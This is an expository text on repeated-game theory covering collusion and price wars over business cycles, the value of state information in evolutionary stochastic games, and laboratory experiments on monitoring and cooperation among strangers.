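The example is based on *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984). In the paper's main model, N firms sell the same product at a constant cost per unit. They all see the current level of demand before setting their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market, so it gains N − 1 times its share of the collusive profit. The other firms respond by selling at cost forever. Demand is independent from one period to the next, so this punishment is equally severe in booms and slumps, but the gain from undercutting is larger in booms.

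Firms can respond by colluding less when demand is high. Suppose two firms each earn 1 from collusion in a slump and 3 in a boom, because a boom brings three times as many customers willing to pay the same price. A firm that undercuts then gains 1 or 3, as in the first game. At δ = 0.55, firms that see demand can cut their boom price until each earns 1.57 instead of 3. Their average profit is then 1.29, compared with 2 if they could not see demand.

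Rotemberg and Saloner also consider firms that can only collude fully or compete fully. In the example, these firms would have to compete in booms, so their average profit would be at most 0.5. Future collusion would then be worth only 0.61, which is too little to deter undercutting even in a slump, so the firms could not collude at all.

The result depends on how long booms last. If demand stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9, a firm in a boom also has more future profit to lose. Future collusion is then worth about 3.2, so the firms can collude fully at δ = 0.55 even though they see demand.

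Rotemberg and Saloner cite evidence from several industries for their theory that booms weaken collusion. Bresnahan found that a competitive model fitted American car prices best in 1955, when production rose by 45%, while a collusive one fitted 1954 and 1956. The worst price wars among railroads between Chicago and New York in the 1880s came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads carried the most grain. The heavy traffic seems to reflect high demand and not just low prices, because the rival lake route stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885, and the harvests were largest in 1884 and 1885. The published version, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, also cites cement prices and price-cost margins. None of this evidence shows how firms would have behaved if they had been unable to see demand.

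In the first game, suppose the players receive a public forecast that is right with probability a. After a forecast of high temptation, they expect to gain 3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a from defecting. At δ = 0.55, they can still always cooperate if a is at most 0.72, but not if the forecast is more accurate.

*Collusion by Algorithm* studies a similar effect in a model of firms that use algorithms to predict demand. Better forecasts help colluding firms match their prices to demand, but also make undercutting more tempting when predicted demand is high. Prices can therefore fall, which benefits customers. Martin and Rasch (2022) find a U-shaped relationship between profits and forecasting ability when firms can cut prices secretly. Profits likely rise again when forecasts are very good because firms can then tell a rival's price cut from a fall in demand. When forecasts are perfect, the outcome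 is the same as if firms could see each other's actions.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

In the models so far, players choose their best actions and coordinate on a good equilibrium. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) instead study strategies that spread by imitation.

In the model, two players interact repeatedly in a good or a bad state. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 1.8 in the good state or 1.3 in the bad one, so when both cooperate, each gains 0.8 or 0.3. The probability that the next state is good depends on the current state and how many players cooperate, so six numbers describe the rule. The first three apply in the good state and the last three in the bad one, each in the order mutual cooperation, one defection, mutual defection. For example, (1,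 0, 0; 1, 1, 1) means that the players stay in the good state only if both cooperate, and always return to it from the bad state.

Players use memory-one strategies, which depend on what both players did in the last round. If they cannot see the state, they choose an action for each of the four possible outcomes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic strategies. If they can see it, they can respond differently in each of the two states, which gives 2⁸ = 256. In either case, they accidentally do the opposite of what they intended in 1% of rounds.

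The population has 100 members. From time to time, one of them compares their average payoff with that of another member and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the other member's payoff minus their own. The parameter β is the strength of selection. When β is 0, payoffs don't matter and the probability is always 1/2. When β is 10, a payoff advantage of 0.1 raises it to 73%. New strategies appear at random, but so rarely that each one either takes over the population or dies out before the next arrives. Kleshnina and colleagues calculate how much of the time the population uses each strategy in the long run, and from this the average cooperation rate. Their value of information is the cooperation rate when players see the state minus the rate when they do not.

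### Two similar games with opposite results

In what Kleshnina and colleagues call the time-out game, given by the rule (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 1), any defection in the good state sends the players to the bad state for one round. With β = 10, players mostly cooperate if they see the state and mostly defect if they don't.

In the conditional-return game, the rule is (1, 0, 0; 1, 1, 0). The only difference is that the players stay in the bad state if both defect there. They cooperate most of the time with or without information, but somewhat more without it.

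A single defection shows why this small change matters. Without information, the main way to sustain cooperation is win-stay, lose-shift. In the time-out game, players who see the state can use a harsher strategy. In the good state, they cooperate only after mutual cooperation. In the bad state, they cooperate after mutual defection but not after a single defection. The table shows both players' actions and the payoff to player 1, who defects in the first round:

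| Round | Time-out game, state unseen | Time-out game, state seen | Conditional return, state unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good: D, C (1.8) | Good: D, C (1.8) | Good: D, C (1.8) |
| 2 | Bad: D, D (0) | Bad: D, D (0) | Bad: D, D (0) |
| 3 | Good: C, C (0.8) | Good: D, D (0) | Bad: C, C (0.3) |
| 4 | Good: C, C (0.8) | Bad: C, C (0.3) | Good: C, C (0.8) |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Constant cooperation would earn player 1 a total of 3.2. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore fails in the time-out game, because the punishment ends too soon. Players who see the state can make the punishment last longer. In the conditional-return game, the bad state itself prolongs the punishment, so players don't need to see the state.

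In the conditional-return game, players who know the state have many more strategies that behave almost like win-stay, lose-shift. Some differ from it only in situations that rarely arise, so they earn nearly the same payoff and can replace it by chance. Defectors can then invade some of the resulting populations.

The benefit of ignorance is modest. Kleshnina and colleagues find that information lowers the cooperation rate by at most 9 percentage points in this game, and by up to 13 points in a variant where players who both defect in the good state stay in it. They note that the benefit appears only for certain error rates, discount factors and mutation rates. It also appears under a different learning rule, in which players compare their payoffs with what another strategy would have earned.

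### How often ignorance helps

If each of the six numbers is 0 or 1, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. As β approaches 0, seeing the state does not change the cooperation rate in 32 of the 64 resulting games, raises it in 16 and lowers it in 16.

This balance comes from a symmetry. When payoffs don't matter, every strategy is equally common in the long run, and players who cannot see the state cooperate half the time on average. If we swap the effects of cooperation and defection in the rule, a cooperation rate of, for example, 55% among informed players becomes 45%. So each game where information helps cooperation is paired with one where it hurts by the same amount.

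In the 32 games where information matters, we can predict its effect by taking the number of states the players can stay in by both cooperating and subtracting the number they can stay in by both defecting. Information helps if the result is positive and hurts if it is negative. The result is 1 − 0 = 1 for the time-out game. It is 1 − 1 = 0 for the conditional-return game, where information makes no difference when selection is very weak.

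The balance disappears when selection is stronger. In 21 of the 64 games, information still makes no difference, either because the players eventually stay in one state forever or because their last actions already reveal the current state. In most of the other 43, information increases cooperation. In the few where it consistently reduces cooperation, players rarely cooperate anyway, so the loss is usually negligible.

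Kleshnina and colleagues then let each of the six numbers be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 games. Information increases cooperation in most of them, and in the games where ignorance increases it, the difference is often small.

They derive an exact formula for one game with a random transition, (1, 0, 0; q, 0, 0). Any defection leads to the bad state, and mutual cooperation there restores the good state with probability q. As β approaches 0, the value of information is

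−3q(1 − q)/(64(1 + q)).

Information lowers the cooperation rate for every q between 0 and 1. The loss is largest at q = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, where the rate falls from 50% to about 49.2%.

The loss can be larger when selection is strong and the good state is slow to return. With β = 10 and q = 0.2, players who cannot see the state use win-stay, lose-shift almost all the time. Players who can see it can use a variant that, after mutual cooperation, keeps cooperating in the good state but defects in the bad one. This variant earns more than win-stay, lose-shift when half the population uses each, but it makes it easier for less cooperative strategies to invade. For larger values of q, seeing the state tends to increase cooperation.

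### Cooperation rates and equilibrium payoffs

In the example with varying temptation, seeing the state makes full cooperation impossible in equilibrium for some discount factors. But in the conditional-return game, win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium when players see the state, so a population that could choose its equilibrium would lose nothing by seeing it. Seeing the state lowers the cooperation rate in this game because the population spends less time using that strategy.

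Two populations that cooperate equally often can have quite different payoffs, because mutual cooperation is worth 0.8 in the good state and only 0.3 in the bad one. When β is close to 0, payoffs hardly affect which strategies spread, so the even split between the 16 games where information helps and the 16 where it hurts reflects the available strategies rather than players' incentives.

The comparison also depends on players having short memories. In the 64 games without random transitions, a player who knew the initial state and remembered every action could work out the current state, so hiding it would make no difference.

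### Players who misread the state

Players may also see the state with errors, rather than perfectly or not at all. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) models a large population that harvests a shared resource, such as a fishery. Each player gets a noisy impression of the stock and judges it to be plentiful or depleted. In the long run, players harvest heavily if they think it is plentiful and lightly if they think it is depleted.

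Players harvest lightly when they think the stock is depleted and heavily otherwise. Let ω be the share of players who think it is depleted, and let θ be the rate at which light harvesters restore the stock divided by the rate at which heavy harvesters deplete it. The stock grows if (1 + θ)ω > 1. Suppose players consider the stock depleted when it seems to be below half its maximum. If their impressions are accurate, the stock settles near that level, because it grows when below it and shrinks when above it.

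If their impressions are pure noise, half of them harvest lightly whatever the true stock. With θ = 2, (1 + θ)ω is 1.5, so the stock grows to its maximum. With θ = 0.5, it is 0.75, and the stock collapses. Patra and colleagues emphasize that noise can prevent collapse, but in this example accurate impressions prevent it as well. Noise removes the response that keeps the stock near the middle, which is good for the resource only if it recovers quickly enough. (The outcome here is the size of the stock, not the players' payoffs.)

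### Players who learn from experience

Even when players can see the state, they may be unsure how the other player will behave. In Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, some players use Bayes' rule to infer their opponent's strategy in each state, then copy it. The study covers the time-out game, the conditional-return game and a stricter game in which only mutual cooperation restores the good state.

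Adding this strategy to a population of simpler ones raises the cooperation rate, most clearly in the time-out game. But that population excludes strategies that use tit-for-tat or always cooperate in the good state. Unconditional cooperators can invade a population of these Bayesian players, and defectors can then invade the cooperators. All players see the state throughout, so the study shows the effect of learning about opponents rather than the value of seeing the state.

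Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, consider players who see only the current state and not what the other player did. They use reinforcement learning, which means that they repeat actions that have led to higher rewards. Cooperation costs c and gives the other player b_A in the good state or b_B in the bad one. Mutual cooperation keeps or restores the good state, and any defection leads to the bad one. Geng and colleagues show that cooperating in both states is a stable outcome of learning if

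δ > c/(b_A − b_B).

With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 1/3. Defecting saves 1 now but makes the next round's state bad, which lowers the defector's payoff in that round by 5 − 2 = 3. In simulations with δ = 0.999, learners who defected at first consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

A player who knew the rules could make this calculation without seeing the state. If the other player always cooperates, a player who defects still gets 3 less in the next round, whether or not either of them can see the state. But the learners in this model do not know the rules. They judge an action by its immediate reward and by the value they have learned to attach to what they see next. If they saw nothing, the next round would look the same whatever they did, and defecting would always seem better by 1. They need to see the state to learn that cooperating is better, even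 though they end up doing the same thing in both states.

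## Experiments with human players

Most of the games discussed so far have many equilibria, so theory alone can't predict what people will do. Economists therefore run experiments in which participants play repeated games for money. Nobody can play forever, so after each round a computer randomly ends the game or continues it. If the game continues with probability 0.9, a risk-neutral player should value future payoffs as if δ were 0.9. Participants usually play several such games in a session, which gives them time to learn.

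### Perfect, public and private monitoring

To isolate the effect of monitoring, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, changed only what players saw in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On average, each player earned 42.2 points if both cooperated and 19.8 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50.2 and the other player 11.8. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9.

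With perfect monitoring, players saw each other's actions. With public monitoring, both players saw a signal of each action that was wrong 10% of the time. With private monitoring, each player saw only the signal of the other's action. The working-paper version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), gives these cooperation rates for the last four games of each session:

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
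|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| First round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| All rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

Participants cooperated as much with private signals as with perfect monitoring, although in theory private signals make cooperation much harder to sustain. They cooperated significantly more with public signals than with perfect monitoring. However, Aoyagi and colleagues note that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether a little public noise raises or lowers cooperation.

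These rates are a weak test of the theory because it is compatible with a wide range of results. In all three treatments, always defecting is an equilibrium, but equilibria with some cooperation also exist.

The simplest belief-free equilibrium makes a more precise prediction about the gap between players' cooperation rates after good and bad signals. This gap has to be larger when signals are noisy, because a defection then has less effect on what the other player sees. With these payoffs, it should be 29 percentage points with perfect monitoring and 37 with either kind of noisy signal. The observed gaps were 35 points with perfect monitoring, 25 with public signals and 30 with private ones, so participants responded most to the signals that should have required the weakest response. This is evidence against one particular equilibrium, not against equilibrium play in general. (In the second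 round alone, the gap was smallest with perfect monitoring, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant.)

Aoyagi and colleagues also estimated which strategies participants used. They listed 15 candidates and looked for the mix that best explained the observed choices, allowing for mistakes:

| Monitoring | Always defect | Most common other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 31% | Copy the other player's last action (18%); defect forever after one defection (12%) |
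| Public | 19% | Always cooperate (20%); defect at least twice after two bad signals in a row (16%) |
| Private | 27% | Keep a running score of signals (20%); defect forever after three bad signals in a row (10%) |

The running score starts at 0, rises by 1 after a good signal and falls by 1 after a bad one, but always stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates unless the score is negative, so one bad signal after several good ones does not stop the player from cooperating.

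Participants who had always cooperated were significantly more likely to keep cooperating after a first bad signal when signals were noisy. This makes sense because a bad signal can be a false alarm, and if both players defected forever after the first bad public signal, they would keep only 37% of the gain from mutual cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift was the main source of cooperation in Kleshnina and colleagues' simulations when players could not see the state. Here it accounted for at most 3% of strategies in any treatment, even though with perfect monitoring and these payoffs it is an equilibrium whenever δ is above 0.36.

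### Retaliating against noisy signals

*Accuracy and retaliation in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2020) reports a similar experiment that varied the accuracy of private signals. Mutual cooperation gave each player 60 points and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector got 70 and the other player 5. After each round, the game continued with probability 29/30. According to the 2019 version of the paper, half of the 224 participants saw signals that were right 90% of the time, and they cooperated in 84.5% of their choices. The others saw signals that were right 70% of the time, and they cooperated in 59.8%.

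The equilibrium predictions in this table again assume that players respond only to the latest signal:

| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92% | 73% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56% | 44% |
| Gap | 36 points | 29 points |
| Gap in equilibrium | 24 points | 47 points |

With the less accurate signals, participants retaliated too weakly to deter defection. A defector gains 10 points immediately and raises the other player's chance of seeing a bad signal by 40 percentage points. This lowers the chance that the other player cooperates in the next round by 0.4 × 0.29, or about 12 percentage points. That cooperation is worth 55 points, so the defector expects to lose only about 6 points. With the more accurate signals, the expected loss is about 15 points, which is enough to deter defection.

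Someone playing against the average participant in the less accurate treatment would therefore have earned more by always defecting. Longer punishments could have changed this, but Kayaba and colleagues estimate that only about 13% of participants in that treatment used them. The researchers suggest that people have reasons to retaliate or hold back besides maximizing their payoffs.

Kayaba and colleagues' strategy estimates also differ from those of Aoyagi and colleagues, who did not include strategies that randomize among their candidates. Kayaba and colleagues included many versions of generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a higher probability after a good signal than after a bad one. These versions, together with ordinary tit-for-tat, accounted for 53% of strategies with the more accurate signals and 59% with the less accurate ones. Strategies that wait for several bad signals accounted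 for 38% and 21%, respectively.

Some players who seem to be counting bad signals may therefore just be randomizing. But the difference between 53% and 38% is not statistically significant, and both kinds of behavior may be common. Few participants randomized as the equilibrium requires. Only 13% of those with the more accurate signals, and 5% of those with the less accurate ones, used a version of generous tit-for-tat with roughly the right gap.

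### Cooperation among strangers

Earlier examples of cooperation among strangers relied on records of past behavior. Kandori showed that members of a finite group can cooperate without records if each player cooperates until meeting a defector and defects from then on. A single defection then spreads through the group and eventually harms the person who started it. This threat can deter patient players from defecting even though they don't know who their partners are.

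In Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, 160 participants played in groups of four. In every round, a computer divided each group into two random pairs. Mutual cooperation gave each player 25 points and mutual defection 10, while a lone defector got 30 and the other player 5. The continuation probability was 0.95. Each treatment had 40 participants:

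| What participants could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only their current partner's action | 59.5% |
| See all actions in the group, without identities | 58.6% |
| See only their current partner's action, and pay 5 points to take 10 from that partner | 74.2% |
| See everyone's past actions, with identities | 81.5% |

When players can see everyone's actions but not who took them, the whole group can respond to a defection at once, which lowers the δ needed for cooperation from 0.44 to 0.25. Giving participants this information did not increase cooperation. The theory did not imply that it would, since δ = 0.95 is well above both thresholds, but the result also suggests that people dislike punishing those who have done nothing wrong. When participants knew who their partners were, they mainly defected against those who had cheated them personally. They paid much less attention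 to how a partner had treated others, although many theories of cooperation based on records depend on that information.

Cooperators who met a defector used the option to take points from their partner 58% of the time. In theory, the option should have made no difference, because using it costs money and an anonymous player who will soon have a different partner gains nothing from it. In the round after meeting a defector, 76% of the cooperators who had paid cooperated again, compared with 47% of those who had not. Paying may have replaced defections that would otherwise have spread through the group, although the people who paid may also have been more cooperative to begin with. The cost of these punishments used up about 60% of the gain from the extra cooperation.

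Duffy and Ochs (2009), in *Cooperative behavior and the frequency of social interaction*, found much less cooperation among strangers. In a 2008 draft, they report on 344 participants, who played in groups of 14 or 6 with a continuation probability of 0.9. When participants in groups of 14 changed partners every round and had no information about their new partners, 43% cooperated in the first round of the first game, but the average cooperation rate over all rounds was 7.5%. When pairs stayed together for a whole game, the average was above 50% and rose with experience. In some sessions, they switched from one arrangement to the other partway through, and cooperation quickly fell when partners began to change or rose when pairs became fixed.

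In another treatment, participants saw what their partner had done in the previous round. In theory, this information could support full cooperation through Takahashi's kind of equilibrium, in which players cooperate 44% of the time with a partner who has just defected. But the average cooperation rate stayed below 20% and was not significantly higher than with no information.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

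| | Camera and Casari | Duffy and Ochs |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 4 | 6 or 14 |
| Continuation probability | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Each player's gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection | 15 points | 10 points |
| Further gain from defecting against a cooperator | 5 points | 10 points |
| Group members in the next game | New | The same |
| Cooperation with experience | Rose | Usually fell |

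Group size seems to matter. Camera and Casari ran four extra sessions with groups of 14, and cooperation fell to 23.6%. These participants played only one game, so they had little time to become discouraged. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Duffy and Ochs's groups of 6 did not cooperate significantly more than their groups of 14. The payoffs in Duffy and Ochs's experiment made defecting more tempting, which may have discouraged cooperation in groups of either size. They also kept the same people together for a whole session, which may have let a bad start affect later games. The two studies differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot show how much each one matters.

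Neither result contradicts the theory, because full cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria in each experiment. Duffy and Ochs calculate that the payoffs in their experiment allow a cooperative equilibrium in groups of up to 30.

People's expectations may help determine which equilibrium they reach. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked participants how many of the other 13 group members would have to cooperate before they would cooperate too. In each session, between 50% and 79% of participants were willing to cooperate if enough others did, and the median number they required was 8. Since far fewer than 8 usually cooperated, most of these participants defected.

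### Markov strategies when the state changes

In all the experiments described so far, the state never changed, so the only Markov equilibrium was to defect in every round. Participants who cooperated in response to past play were not following it. Markov strategies are more likely to describe how people play when the state changes, because players can then respond to current conditions.

In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) added changing states to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Across several simple games of this kind, participants tended toward conditional cooperation, a non-Markov strategy of cooperating if the other player did.

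A later experiment, *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2019), compared games in which players' choices determine the next state with games in which chance does. If defecting leads to a worse state, the defector loses from the change of state as well as from the other player's response, whereas only the other player's response can deter defection when chance determines the state.

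The supplement describes a game of the first kind with a high and a low state. Vespa and Wilson show that defecting in both states is the only Markov perfect equilibrium. If the players planned to cooperate in either state regardless of past play, at least one of them would gain by defecting there.

Vespa and Wilson found that participants readily took into account how their choices affected later states, as theories of history-dependent play predict. This is evidence against assuming that people always use Markov strategies, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

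Economists who study real markets often assume Markov play. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, tested how much error this assumption causes. Participants played a simple game in which firms enter and leave a market. Salz and Vespa estimated the game's parameters as if the participants were playing a Markov perfect equilibrium. They used the estimates to predict behavior under different conditions and compared the predictions with how participants played under those conditions in the experiment. Collusion caused some prediction errors, but most were modest. In a game this simple, the Markov assumption could still give useful predictions even if participants did not play that way.
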